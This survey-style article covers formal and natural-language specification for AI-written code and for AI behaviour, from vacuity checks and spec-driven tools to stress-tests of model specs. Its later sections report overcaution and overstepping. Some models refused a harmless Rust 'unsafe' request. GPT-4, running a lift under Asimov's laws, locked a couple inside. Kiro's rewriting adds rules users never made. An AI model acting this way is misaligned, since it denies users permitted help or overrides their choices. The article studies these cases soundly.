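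The four scores are more useful for repairing a contract than for ranking contracts. On the 55 specifications that allowed a comparison, FormalBench's single score agreed more closely with human ratings of completeness than the four scores did.

A larger limitation is that the "correct" outputs come from running the reference code. If that code has a bug, a specification scores better by accepting the wrong outputs. This matters little in a benchmark with reliable code, but on a real project the code may be what the developer wants to check.

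### Contracts that hold trivially

Houdini, a tool much older than language models, had the highest verification rate in the study by Misu and colleagues. The verifier accepted its contracts for 94% of the methods in one benchmark. Houdini proposes many conditions from templates and removes those the verifier disproves. But the verifier never disproves a precondition, so Houdini keeps preconditions that contradict each other. In 90.7% of Houdini's verified contracts with a postcondition, the precondition ruled out every valid test input.

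A property that holds only because its conditions never arise is called vacuous. In model checking, where a tool explores the possible states of a system, the usual example is "every request eventually gets a reply", which is true of a model in which nobody makes a request. A vacuity check looks for parts of a property that have no effect on the result. Goldweber and colleagues cite a double-spending vulnerability that Notional Finance found in January 2022 in a verified smart contract already in use. Part of the contract's specification was vacuous, and manual inspection had missed this.

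For a contract with precondition P and postcondition Q, three simple checks catch the extreme cases:

- At least one input is valid: ∃x P(x).
- Every valid input has an acceptable output: ∀x (P(x) → ∃y Q(x, y)).
- At least one output is wrong for a valid input: ∃x ∃y (P(x) ∧ ¬Q(x, y)).

The middle check would catch the binary-search contract that rules out -1 when the number is absent. It would also catch GPT-5.3-Codex's precondition for the rectangle problem, which allowed sets of rectangles for which the required point does not exist.

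Systems that run continuously need a stronger version of this check, called a realizability check. A set of requirements is realizable if some controller can meet all of them whatever its surroundings do. NASA's requirements tool FRET includes this check. Suppose a pump must run whenever a tank is low, and must never run while a hatch is open. These requirements don't contradict each other, but no controller can meet both if someone opens the hatch while the tank is low. The engineers have to decide which rule takes priority, or assume that the two situations never coincide, which could be false.

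These checks need no tests or reference answers, but they find only specifications that nobody could have wanted. GPT-4's faulty contract for shared elements passes all three, because it accepts any two arrays as input, always allows an empty list as output, and rejects [6] for the example arrays.

### Comparing separate versions

A second version of the same requirement can expose less obvious faults. Sun, Sheng and colleagues (2023), in *Clover*, compare a program's code, its contract and its description in English. Dafny checks that the code meets the contract. In five further checks, GPT-4 has to reconstruct one version from another:

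| GPT-4 is given | GPT-4 writes | Comparison with the original |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | Code | Same outputs on a set of inputs |
| Description | Code | Same outputs on a set of inputs |
| Description | Contract | Dafny proves them equivalent |
| Contract | Description | GPT-4 judges whether they match |
| Code | Description | GPT-4 judges whether they match |

Reconstructing code from the contract is meant to catch contracts that are too loose, since a loose contract should lack the information needed to recover the program. Clover hides the function's name so that GPT-4 can't guess the function's purpose from it, though a loose contract may still give a good hint.

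On textbook-level programs, Clover accepted 87% of the correct examples and none of the deliberately wrong ones. It also found six incorrect programs in an existing collection. But it requires that the description, code and contract each determine a single result for every input, which many real requests don't do.

Translating a contract back into English also lets someone who can't read formal notation check it, but the translation may hide the contract's flaws. A model could describe GPT-4's faulty contract as "returns the shared elements without repeats", which is what the user wanted. An accurate translation would be "returns only shared elements, without repeats, but may leave some out".

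Comparing versions works best when their errors differ. If two translators each misread 10% of requests and their mistakes are unrelated, both will misread the same request only 1% of the time. But if the same phrases mislead both in the same way, they will share a misreading 10% of the time, and comparing them will reveal none of these errors. Versions from one model are likely to be closer to the second case, as Claude Sonnet 4.5's identical readings of "maximum value" suggest. If GPT-4 always takes "remove duplicates" to mean keeping one copy, it can write a description, a contract and a program that pass all of Clover's checks but are all wrong for a user who wanted every copy of a repeated number removed.

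In *The Faithfulness Gap*, Mohammad and Sheikh (2026) compare the consequences of a statement instead of complete versions of it. A model reads a mathematical statement in English and writes related statements that should follow from it or imply it. Lean then checks whether the same implications hold for the formal translation.

Tests need to check both what a formal condition implies and what implies it. Suppose the condition should be "n is divisible by 6", but the translation requires divisibility by 12. Everything that follows from the intended condition also follows from the stricter one, so checking consequences alone would not reveal the error. Checking the other direction would reveal it, because n = 18 implies the intended condition but not the translated one.

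The method caught 89.6% of the unfaithful translations in the researchers' benchmark and wrongly flagged 3.0% of the faithful ones. An AI judge caught 63.3%, and checking whether the translation compiles caught 41.2%. The benchmark somewhat favours the method, because the related statements target the same four kinds of error that the benchmark contains. However, those four kinds also made up 94% of the errors in a separate sample of 400 real translations. A harder problem is that a model also writes the related statements, so it can misread the English the same way the translator did.

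### Proof that two specifications differ

An AI judge can report a fault that isn't there, as GPT-5.2 often did with translations by newer models. *Counterexample-Carrying FormalRx* proposes that every claim of a mistranslation come with a witness, a small piece of evidence that Lean can check. For the shared-elements contracts, the list [4] would be such a witness, because the faulty version accepts it and the corrected version rejects it, which shows that the two differ without relying on the judge's opinion.

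But a witness doesn't show which version is right. In the experiment, GPT-4.1-mini tried to produce witnesses for 204 examples. When it decided for itself which version was intended, Lean accepted 33 of its witnesses. When it was given the correct version, Lean accepted only 21. The paper suggests that part of the apparent success came from letting the model choose the version.

Feedback from Lean raised that figure from 33 to 48, but only 13 examples met a stricter standard that also required the model to identify the direction of the difference correctly. GPT-4.1-mini is a small, old model, and current ones may do far better. But even if a current model failed to find a witness, that wouldn't prove that two specifications are equivalent.

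### Checking a specification against a running system

When the software already exists, its recorded behaviour can be used to test the specification. *Can Code Specify a System Precisely Enough to Formally Verify It?* (Dubray, 2026) studies the payment software of a restaurant that Dubray owns. The software has to keep the cash register, the card terminal and the payment company Finix in agreement.

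Each test gives the specification a recorded state and an action, and the specification has to predict the state that followed. There were 101 of these steps, taken from 23 scenarios. Handwritten specifications predicted all of them, and removing either of two important rules made three predictions fail, so the recordings could reveal a missing rule. The specifications that Claude Fable 5 wrote from the source code also predicted every step, while those by the smaller Haiku 4.5 averaged 95.8% in the simplest of three formats.

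Recordings show what a system does, which may not be what it should do. In two scenarios, the software accepted $16.80 for a $21.80 order and marked the order as paid. A specification had to reproduce this mistake to get a perfect score. Dubray also used a model checker to compare the system with explicit requirements, such as never losing track of a charge. The whole audit found seven gaps in how the software handled failures, including the underpayment.

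The recordings also came from an emulator, a program that imitates Finix's service. Claude models had written the payment software, and the emulator was built in the same project from the same understanding of Finix. When the software sends a payment request twice, Finix returns an error that identifies the original payment. The software looked for the payment's identifier in a field that the emulator provided but the real service did not.

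A single test on Finix's own test server showed that the software's whole procedure for recovering from duplicate requests could never have run. No number of recordings from the emulator would have revealed this, because the emulator returned the same incorrect error message that the software was written to handle.

*HoldSpec* (2026) reports a similar experience with a formal model of card holds, the temporary reservations a hotel might place on a guest's card. The model was wrong three times, and each time the researchers found the error by running the model's tests against something that didn't share its assumptions. They compared the documented behaviour of the payment companies Stripe and Adyen but didn't test either company's live service, so any mistakes in the documentation could have gone unnoticed.

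### Where the intent comes from

Neither the formal tools nor Finix's real service could have revealed one of the restaurant's requirements, because it depended on whom the owner trusted with money. An early version of the repair automatically refunded partial payments. But the restaurant's system has no separate refund permissions for employees, so this would have let every employee issue refunds. Dubray noticed the problem as the restaurant's owner and removed the automatic refunds.

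Checks for contradictions can work from the specification alone, but finding a plausible specification that is wrong for this user takes outside information, such as tests, a separate description, recordings of a real system or a person who reads the result. Goldweber and colleagues' tools can find behaviour that a specification allows and the program never shows, but a person still has to decide whether anyone wanted that behaviour.

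## How much specification is worth writing?

Few developers write formal contracts, but spec-driven development, which relies on specifications in English, has spread quickly since 2025. In July 2026, *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced* (Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues) counted 85,300 public GitHub repositories with specification files, though 13,749 of them came from a single app generator.

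### What Spec Kit, Kiro and Tessl do with a request

GitHub's Spec Kit turns a request into a series of text files. A "constitution" holds principles for the whole project. For each feature, the agent writes spec.md, which describes what the software should do, then plan.md, which describes how to build it, then a list of tasks. It writes code only after that. In an optional step before the plan, the agent asks the developer about unclear points.

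Amazon's Kiro uses three files, requirements.md, design.md and tasks.md, and the developer normally approves each one before moving to the next. The requirements follow fixed sentence patterns called EARS, as in "WHEN an order is canceled, THE Order System SHALL refund all payments". Tessl's approach is more radical. Agentic Software Engineering's *Spec-Driven Development* explains that the specification replaces the code as the main artefact.

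Birgitta Böckeler of the consultancy Thoughtworks tried all three in September 2025. Böckeler (2025), in *Understanding Spec-Driven-Development*, distinguishes three levels of commitment:

- spec-first: the developer writes a specification for the task at hand;
- spec-anchored: the team keeps it and updates it as the feature changes;
- spec-as-source: people edit only the specification and never touch the code.

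All the approaches Böckeler found were at least spec-first, and Kiro seemed to be only that. A summary of *Understanding Spec-Driven-Development* reports that Böckeler liked the principle but found that the tools created too much to review, gave a false sense of control and didn't adapt well to problems of different sizes. Böckeler also compared spec-as-source to model-driven development, an earlier attempt to generate software from abstract models, which failed partly because it was too rigid. Language models could add unpredictability to that rigidity.

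### Kiro's search for conflicts and gaps

In May 2026, as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported, Kiro gained an optional check of the requirements themselves. Kiro's *Requirements analysis* explains how it works:

1. A language model rewrites vague requirements as testable ones.
2. The model translates each requirement into formal logic several times, and a solver groups the translations that are equivalent.
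3. The solver searches the combined rules for conflicts and gaps.
4. Kiro turns each finding into a question with two suggested answers, one of which keeps the requirement as it is.

The grouping resembles the tools that sample several programs for one request. Kiro measures disagreement by semantic entropy, usually defined as

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of translations in group i. If ten translations all agree, H is 0 and Kiro trusts them. If they split evenly between two readings, H is 1, and Kiro would typically ask the user. If all ten differ, H is about 3.3, and the requirement probably needs rewriting. In Kiro's example, "remove the record" could mean erasing it or hiding it while keeping it for audits. But if the model misreads a requirement the same way every time, H is 0 and Kiro trusts the wrong translation.

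The search for conflicts covers something that sampling doesn't. Four of the rules in Kiro's example are, in simplified form:

- if a customer submits an order and the item is in stock, fulfil it;
- if the item isn't in stock, place the order on backorder;
- never place an order on backorder;
- never fulfil an order while it is cancelled and refunded.

A careful reader would notice that the second and third rules conflict. The conflict between the first and last rules is much easier to miss because it arises only when a customer resubmits a cancelled order for an item in stock. The solver finds both conflicts. Fazelnia, Mirakhorli and Bagheri (2024) had already combined ChatGPT with a solver to find conflicts of this kind, such as rules that require an administrator to approve transactions but deny the administrator access to the database needed to approve them.

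According to Kiro's announcement, the tool's formal rules often lack background knowledge, such as the fact that nobody can cancel an order before submitting it. The solver can therefore report problems in situations that never occur. The announcement gives no accuracy figures.

The rewriting step has a different risk because the model can add business decisions that the user didn't make. One example starts with five requirements for letting owners delete a property from a platform. The model adds a rule that the platform must reject the deletion if the property has active leases. The rule is sensible, but it wasn't in the original requirements. Kiro also lets a model answer the questions on the user's behalf, which saves time but replaces the user's intent with another guess.

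According to Kiro's *Analyze Requirements*, updated in November 2026, the analysis takes minutes and developers can skip it for small or well-understood specifications.

### Does writing a specification first help?

There is little controlled evidence. The best experiment is reported in *How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code* (Onagh and Nayebi, 2026). In it, 72 people each worked with ChatGPT-4o on one of two small Python tasks, such as suggesting free meeting times. A third started at once, while the others first filled in a short or a detailed template. Everyone then predicted how well their program would do on 33 hidden tests.

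| What participants wrote first | Average failed tests | Error in the predicted pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21.5 | 22.8 points too high |
| Goal, inputs, outputs, acceptance criteria, constraints and assumptions | 19.7 | 5.7 points too high |
| A detailed template that also covered invariants, forbidden behaviour, edge cases and tie-breaking rules | 11.4 | 22.2 points too low |

The short template hardly helped, while the detailed one nearly halved the failures. That reduction was no longer statistically significant in a second analysis that adjusted for the task and for multiple comparisons. The researchers also based some hidden tests on "plausible domain rules" that the task didn't state. The detailed template may have helped participants guess those rules, which benefits a user only if they would have wanted the same ones. Only one of the 72 programs passed every test.

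People who used the detailed template were about as underconfident as those who wrote nothing were overconfident, though the paper presents the change in confidence as an improvement. Underconfidence is usually the safer mistake, but it can lead people to waste time checking good code.

The study can't show which headings made the difference. Programs whose specifications included acceptance criteria did worse, which Onagh and Nayebi attribute to harder specifications. A simpler explanation is that the short template had a heading for acceptance criteria and the detailed one didn't.

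Experiments with agents support the same conclusion, but less directly. In *SpecFirst* (2026), adding a separate agent that writes a behavioural specification before coding starts raised pass rates for every model tested. *CodeSpec* (2026) reports that an agent guided by executable specifications completed 28 of 200 feature tasks, compared with 25 for a minimal agent using the same model. The guided agent cost $0.16 per task, compared with $0.09 for the minimal one. *Spec Kit Agents* (2026) reports that adding repository checks to the Spec Kit workflow raised its score on 300 GitHub issues from 56.5% to 58.2%, a difference of about five issues. Both versions wrote specifications, so the comparison doesn't show whether writing them helped.

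Evidence from real projects is harder to interpret. *The EPIC Framework for Spec-Driven Development* (Claudino, Xing and colleagues, 2026) scored the specifications in 114 repositories. In the third with the best specifications, 11.8% of commits were bug fixes, compared with 20.4% in the worst third. But the repositories with better specifications also had a median of 12.5 contributors instead of 3, and the results for bugs relative to code size were mixed. Larger or more experienced teams might write both better specifications and better code.

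Most of the practitioners in the study by Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues said that specifications made agents more reliable, but they couldn't separate this effect from improvements in the models. One team reported on Reddit that its spec-driven runs used two to three times as many tokens and took about twice as long, and that it couldn't prove the code was better. But *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) found that careful task specification can substantially reduce token use on some tasks.

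### Where a complete specification works

3DGen, which turns internet standards into verified parsers, is a case where a complete formal specification is clearly worth writing. AI agents write the specification in a small formal language called 3D, and a compiler generates the parsing code from it, so nobody has to write that code or prove it correct by hand.

The header of a UDP packet shows why such formats suit the method. It has four two-byte fields: source port, destination port, length and checksum. The length counts the bytes in the header and the data, so it can't be less than 8. A format language needs only the list of fields and a few conditions like this one. The compiler can use them to generate code that never reads past the end of the packet.

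The agents could still misread the standard. If they thought the length excluded the header, the compiler would produce a parser with the wrong rule. But testing the parser against real packets and existing implementations would quickly expose the mistake, because many people already depend on the same reading.

*Specifications Don't Exist*, an essay from the formal methods company Galois, lists traits that useful formal specifications tend to share. They use simple mathematics and are easy to reason about. They describe behaviour at a clear boundary, designers and users agree on them, and they change little as the system evolves. Few systems have specifications with all these traits. Compilers, cryptographic libraries, parsers and small operating-system kernels do, and they are also the main successes of formal verification.

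A file format can be hard to specify formally even when it has a well-maintained standard, as PDF does. Many PDF files don't follow the standard exactly. Users blame the PDF reader when a file won't open, so every reader tries to repair faulty files, and each does it differently. Galois spent several years on a formal description of PDF, with help from the association that maintains the standard. The result matched neither what existing readers do nor what Galois thought they should do.

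### Systems with no specification to recover

Galois argues that for systems such as web browsers and word processors, there is reason to think nobody can write a precise and coherent specification, which is a stronger claim than that most teams haven't written one. Different documents, tests and users support different answers about what the software should do, and for many situations nobody has an answer. When Galois asks clients whether some behaviour should be allowed, they often reply that they have never thought about it. If AI makes proofs easy to produce, Galois expects people to verify every compiler and small kernel and then get stuck, because AI can't tell them what they should want other software to do.

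This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to verify a whole browser, but less of a problem for proving particular things about one, because a partial specification needs agreement only on the behaviour it covers. Galois itself gives the example of the Rust compiler's check for memory errors, which works without any description of what a program is for. The proofs for the 123 open-source libraries are useful for the same reason.

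A developer can also write a partial specification that rules out only the likely misreadings and leaves unstated whatever the model will probably get right. For example, a single test can show which reading of "remove duplicates" the developer wants. This takes little effort, but it protects only against misreadings that the developer has thought of or a tool has identified.

### Is a detailed specification just code?

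Another objection is that a specification detailed enough to remove all doubt is itself a program. Somebody has to decide what happens in every case, and this is most of the work of programming, whether the decisions are written in English or Python. 3D supports the objection, since a compiler turns a 3D description directly into a parser.

Ordinary specifications also tend to become more like code. Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues estimate that 77.6% of the specifications in 266 active repositories contain implementation detail. Three-quarters of those name details such as classes, functions, file paths or library versions. Spec Kit tells users to leave such detail out. Some include it anyway because they don't trust the agent with a complex task, or because the agent can't know about a company's internal software.

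A specification can determine the correct output for every input without determining how to compute it. Sorting a list of integers needs only two conditions: no element of the output is larger than the next, and the output contains each integer exactly as many times as the input does. These conditions allow only one correct output for each input, but every sorting algorithm satisfies them, including long and highly optimised ones.

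The saving is therefore largest when a result is easy to describe and hard to compute. A short statement of what a database's clients may observe can cover thousands of lines of code that keep its servers in agreement. The saving is often smaller for business software. Each rule in Kiro's order example would become roughly one branch in the program, so a complete specification of such a system could be about as long as its code.

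### Waterfall development and prototypes

In waterfall development, a team finishes the requirements before the design and the design before the code, so it may discover a wrong requirement only at the end. François Zaninotto argues that spec-driven development brings waterfall back. Conffab's *Spec-Driven Development* (2025) describes the worry that heavy documentation will keep a team from adapting. In *Spec Driven Development isn’t Waterfall*, Brooker (2026) calls the comparison a common misconception. Brooker is an engineer at Amazon Web Services, which makes Kiro.

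The specifications in public repositories look more like notes on individual changes than waterfall documents. In the sample Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues studied, the median repository had 19 specifications of 673 words each, excluding OpenSpec's change records. An agent can draft a specification in minutes, and practitioners said they usually revised the drafts several times.

But short documents don't help if nobody reads them. Most of the tool users interviewed read their specifications only in part or had other agents review them. A developer who approves three long files without reading them has the paperwork of waterfall development without its main benefit, agreement on what to build.

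When an idea is vague, a prototype may be more useful than a specification. Some practitioners build one first and write the specification once they know what they want. Kiro also recommends skipping specifications when prototyping without clear goals. As in Smith's factoring example, people may recognise a wrong result that they didn't think to rule out. Coding agents have made it easy to build a version just to learn from it.

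People learn from a prototype only what they notice when they try it, and they may not notice a security hole. It helps to write down what they learned and start the real version from scratch, since models in SWE-Clar did much worse when they kept asking questions while coding.

### Thirty days or ninety?

A specification also takes time to maintain after the code is finished. *Who Keeps the Spec Honest?* (Eisele, 2026) describes a shopping-cart policy in a project that used IBM's coding agent Bob. A limit in the design document changed from 30 to 90 days, but the code still used 30. Every test passed because the tests also checked for 30. The links between requirements and tests were intact too, since they recorded only which test belonged to which requirement.

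A test for the change would have caught this. Suppose the limit sets how long a shop keeps an abandoned cart. The shop should keep a 60-day-old cart under the new limit but not the old one, so a test with that cart fails until somebody updates the code. Somebody still has to know that the change was intentional, because a tool that finds 90 in the document and 30 in the code can report the conflict but can't determine which number is right.

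This kind of drift may be common, although the available figures don't measure it directly. In the repositories with active specifications, 81.5% of specification files had only one recorded commit. Many were records of finished changes, which nobody needs to update. But 47.4% of OpenSpec's "capability specs", which should describe what the system currently does, also had only one commit. Some of these may still be accurate because the behaviour never changed.

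Implementation detail makes a specification harder to maintain. If a specification names a function, it becomes outdated when a developer renames the function, even though the software behaves as before. An article from O'Reilly recommends deleting descriptions of the code once the code exists, and keeping what code expresses badly, such as business reasons, safety limits and agreements with other systems. If the old descriptions remain, an agent may read an old plan as a current instruction and try to follow both the plan and the code.

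### When more specification pays

Upkeep and review belong in the decision of what to write. Let e₀ be the chance that the agent gets a requirement wrong if nobody writes it down, and e₁ the chance if somebody does. Let L be the cost of the mistake, w the cost of writing and reviewing the requirement, and m the cost of keeping it current. Writing it down pays when

(e₀ − e₁)L > w + m.

Suppose a sentence in a specification takes five minutes to write and review and another ten to maintain, and lowers the chance of a mistake from 10% to 2%. It is worth writing if the mistake would do more harm than losing about three hours of work. A rule against exposing customers' data easily meets that threshold, but one specifying the colour of a button probably doesn't.

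Nobody can measure these values precisely, but they suggest where more detail is worthwhile:

| Condition | Why it helps | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can't infer the rule | e₀ is high | A company's refund policy |
| A mistake is expensive or hard to notice | L is high | Deleting data or granting access |
| The result is easier to state than to compute | w is low | Sorting or reading a network packet |
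| People agree on the behaviour and it rarely changes | w and m are low | A published standard |
| A tool can check the requirement after every change | e₁ and m are lower | An acceptance test |

The O'Reilly article reaches similar conclusions from experience. It recommends more specification for routine data processing, where tests are easy to write. It also recommends more for work that passes between agents, since the second agent may treat the first one's misreading as fact. For exploratory work, it recommends stating what must not happen and which decisions need a person, and leaving the outcome open.

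## Does the same limit apply to rules written for AI models and agents?

Companies also write specifications for how AI systems should behave. An airline may require its chatbot to follow a refund policy, and AI developers publish long documents on how their models should treat users. A solver can check some of these rules once they are translated into logic, but broader rules are harder to translate.

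### From a company handbook to logical rules

Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a tool called Automated Reasoning checks, which compares a chatbot's answers with a company's policy. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* explains how it works:

1. The company uploads a document, such as an HR handbook.
2. The tool extracts variables and rules from it, such as "full-time employees with more than 12 months of service are eligible for parental leave".
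3. The policy's owner reviews the rules and tests them on sample questions and answers.
4. When the chatbot answers a question, several language models separately translate the question and answer into the policy's variables.
5. If enough translations agree, a solver checks whether the answer follows from the rules, contradicts them or depends on something nobody has mentioned. If too few agree, the tool reports an ambiguity and shows the competing translations, with a case that separates them.

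The owner doesn't need to read logic. A report links each rule to the sentences that support it, and the tool can generate situations for the owner to mark as possible or impossible. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) describes a new way for the tool to work out which changes would make a policy pass the owner's tests. This saves effort, but faults that no test covers can remain.

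An approval also covers only what the policy's variables can express. In AWS's example, a student claims that a fake doctor's note entitles them to hand in homework late. If no variable records whether a note is genuine, the tool may approve the claim, though it will probably list the fake note as something it couldn't translate.

The policy itself can be ambiguous too. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (An, Bayless and colleagues) illustrates the tool with an invented policy on park fees. A senior asks whether $35.40 is enough for a low-season visit, and a chatbot says no. Two Claude models accepted that answer, but the solver found a way to pay the fee with that amount. The visitor buys $15 of park credit for $9 and pays the remaining $23.13 of the fee in cash. With 10% tax on the $32.13 spent, the total is $35.34.

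This result assumes that "the final expense", which the policy says is taxed, means the money spent. If it means the full fee, the cheapest visit costs $35.75 and the chatbot was right. The tool gave its translation the highest confidence score, but that score covers only the translation of the question and answer, not the reading of the policy.

Real policies have the same problem. Ryanair's refund policy says that passengers may get a refund if their flight is at least five hours late, but it doesn't make clear whether this includes passengers who flew anyway, and only the airline can settle that. After a person spent several hours correcting the formal version of this policy, the tool approved 45.5% of correct answers, up from 25%, and no wrong ones, down from two. However, the test had only 62 answers, and about two-thirds of them were available during the corrections.

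### What "99% accuracy" leaves out

AWS's *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025) doesn't define the figure in its title. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) describes it as "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses". The advertised figure may come from other tests, but the 99% that An and colleagues report measures something different. They ran the tool three times on each of 563 questions and answers, using formal policies that nobody had corrected:

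| | Approved | Not approved |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 169 | 962 |
| Other answers | 10 | 548 |

The tool's reported "soundness" is 99.4% because only 10 of its 1,689 decisions were wrong approvals. By this definition, a tool that rejected everything would be 100% sound. About one in 18 of the answers this tool actually approved was wrong. It approved only 14.9% of the correct answers, and 42.4% of all its decisions were right.

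An and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off and argue that it suits regulated industries. A bank may lose far more by wrongly promising an interest-free loan than by passing a correct answer to an employee for review. A chatbot can also use the tool's feedback to revise a rejected answer. On policies from six businesses, three rounds of revision raised the share of approved answers from 9% to 46%, though the tool that gave the feedback also judged the revised answers. None of these figures measure whether the written policy was what the company wanted.

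### Assumptions that contracts leave out

A strict solver can be useful because it does not fill gaps. *Know Your Limits* (Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues, 2026) studied this with clauses from real non-disclosure agreements. In an existing dataset, people had labelled whether a statement follows from a clause, contradicts it or does neither. The researchers relabelled 400 examples by a stricter standard, under which a statement follows only if it cannot be false when the clause is true.

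By this standard, 71 statements that people had accepted no longer followed from their clauses, and 18 supposed contradictions disappeared. For example, one clause lets the recipient use confidential information only for the purpose for which the other party disclosed it. It doesn't follow that the recipient may use it only for purposes stated in the agreement, because the agreement may not state the purpose of the disclosure.

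Some of these gaps don't matter. For example, another clause covers all information regardless of the form in which someone discloses it. Under the strict standard, it doesn't follow that the clause covers spoken information, because that requires assuming that speech is a form of disclosure, which few lawyers would question. The two people who applied the strict standard agreed on only 81% of the labels, and most of their disagreements were about whether a statement needed an extra assumption.

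Language models usually supplied the missing assumptions without being asked. Claude Sonnet 4.6 matched 83.0% of the strict labels when it classified the formal translations itself, compared with 74.5% when a solver classified them. But the models were supposed to report what the solver would conclude, and all five sometimes gave a definite answer where the solver found too little information. The best model did this in 15% of cases and the worst in 52%, although the 52% includes many translations that the solver couldn't use.

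The abstract of *Know Your Limits*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, says the key challenge is the lack of a clear boundary between valid inference and unjustified assumption. The paper proposes having the solver find the smallest set of assumptions that would change its answer, then letting a lawyer accept or reject them. The lawyer would answer a few specific questions instead of formalizing a whole contract. The researchers haven't tested this yet.

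### Stress-testing the Model Spec

OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution describe how the companies want their models to behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the document a "formal framework for model behavior", but it is written in English prose. No solver can check an answer against it, so a person or another model has to judge whether the answer complies.

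Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, looked for conflicts and gaps in model specifications by making models choose between two worthwhile values. They started with 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations and drew 150,000 random pairs. Three models then wrote requests in which the two values conflict, including versions that favour one of the values. In one request, a user wants to tell a company's board that moving to the cloud will definitely halve its IT costs, with no caveats.

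This produced more than 410,000 requests, which twelve models from four companies answered. Claude 4 Opus scored how strongly each answer favoured each value, from 0 to 6. For each request, the researchers measured disagreement as the standard deviation of the scores on whichever value divided the models more. They counted 1.5 or more as high, the level reached when half the answers score 6 and the other half score 3. Removing similar requests left about 300,000, of which more than 70,000 divided most of the models.

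They then had three models judge whether answers from five OpenAI models complied with the Model Spec. If the answers differ widely and the text is clear, at least one answer should comply. If none does, the text may be at fault. These are the results by majority vote, where "failed" includes answers that the judges found ambiguous:

| Sample of 1,000 requests | At least one model failed | All five failed |
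|---|---|---|
| Random | 23.9% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among all twelve models | 60.7% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among OpenAI's models | 82.1% | 5.1% |

In a finer comparison, all five models failed on 9.7% of the requests with the most disagreement and 0.7% of those with the least. Disagreement is therefore useful for deciding which requests to examine. It is weaker evidence that the text is faulty, because requests that models disagree on may simply be harder. The researchers did find real conflicts when they read examples. Under the Model Spec, models should assume good intentions but also avoid helping with harm, and some requests could serve either legitimate research or a dangerous purpose.

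They also found gaps in the rules. When a user in a dangerous area asked how to build weapons for self-defence, every OpenAI model refused to explain how to make a gun. Some suggested safer forms of protection and others offered no alternative, but the judges found that all the answers complied with the rules.

As with code, models can agree on a questionable reading. All five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. The researchers consider this a violation, because the Model Spec says that no topic is off limits. But the spec also asks for factual accuracy, so someone has to decide which principle comes first.

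The judges often interpreted the Model Spec differently. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1% of the answers, while each of the others flagged about 36%. In one case, a parent wanted a science curriculum without evolution or climate change. OpenAI's o3 approved the curriculum because it contained nothing false, while Claude 4 Sonnet rejected it as inaccurate because it left out established science. The Model Spec doesn't specify whether an omission can be a factual error.

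Clearer rules wouldn't fix every failure. Some larger models refused a harmless programming request because it involved Rust's "unsafe" feature, while smaller ones helped. A language model also doesn't come with a proof that it follows its developer's rules, the way a program can come with a proof that it meets its specification. How reliably a model does what its developer intended is therefore limited by both the text of the rules and the training.

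### Borrowing from the courts

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem et al., 2025) gives an example of how much can depend on interpretation. GPT-4 was told to operate a lift under Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to let a human come to harm through inaction. When a couple asked to go to the lobby during an outbreak of a deadly virus, GPT-4 locked them in the lift for their own safety. It later let them out because keeping them there had become more harmful.

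The researchers also adapted 56 one-line rules from Anthropic's 2023 constitution and had five open-weight models judge whether chatbot conversations complied with them. For 20 of the rules, at least one judge dissented in more than half of the conversations. For the rule that a response must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", this happened in more than 85%. Most answers about cooking or code indicate no desire at all, so a judge has to decide whether that breaks the rule.

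Courts limit this kind of disagreement with principles of interpretation, such as keeping to the literal words or following the law's purpose. Giving the judges one of 12 such principles generally reduced disagreement on the five most disputed rules, but the principles that helped varied by rule.

The other remedy is to rewrite the rule. A model proposes new versions, a judge applies all 12 principles to each, and the version with the least disagreement is chosen. The researchers measure disagreement by entropy, as Kiro does.

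| Original rule | Rewritten rule | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | Don't promote or condone them | 0.265 → 0.027 |
| Minimize overall threats to humanity | Prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm to humanity | 0.413 → 0.033 |

A literal reader could say that a pasta recipe breaks the original rule because it doesn't oppose torture, but nobody would say that it breaks the new one by promoting torture. The new rule is clearer but weaker, since it allows a neutral description of torture that the original might not. Most of the seven people who reviewed the changes saw no substantial shift in meaning.

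The second rewrite's success is less easy to explain, since the new rule seems almost as vague as the old one. Perhaps so few ordinary answers involve actions against global risks that every reading of the rule leads to the same judgement. A rule that every possible answer satisfies would also have a disagreement score of 0, so a low score doesn't show that a rule is good. He and his colleagues accept that consistent judgements may still differ from what the rule's author intended.

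The companies also revise their documents. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), an August update to the Model Spec clarified how models should handle false premises and removed guidance written for models that predate reasoning models. In January 2026, Anthropic replaced its list of principles with a document that explains the reasons behind them, so the results for one-line rules may not apply to it.

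### Can anyone specify "harm"?

Dalrymple and colleagues made a more ambitious proposal in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). They want AI systems to come with a quantitative safety guarantee, such as an upper limit on the probability of a particular accident. This requires three parts:

- a world model, which describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings;
- a safety specification, which states what must or must not happen;
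- a verifier, which shows that the system meets the specification in the world model.

The world model does the job of the domain assumptions in Zave and Jackson's formula.

An obvious objection is that nobody can define "harm" formally. The proposal's answer is that a safety specification can be any property that people want, and the world model needs only enough detail for that property and its setting. Three possible rules for an insulin pump show how much this helps:

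| Rule | What a formal version needs |
|---|---|
| Never deliver more than a set dose in an hour | A reliable record of past doses |
| Never let blood sugar fall below a set level | A model of how the patient responds to insulin, food and exercise |
| Never harm the patient | A much broader model and a definition of harm |

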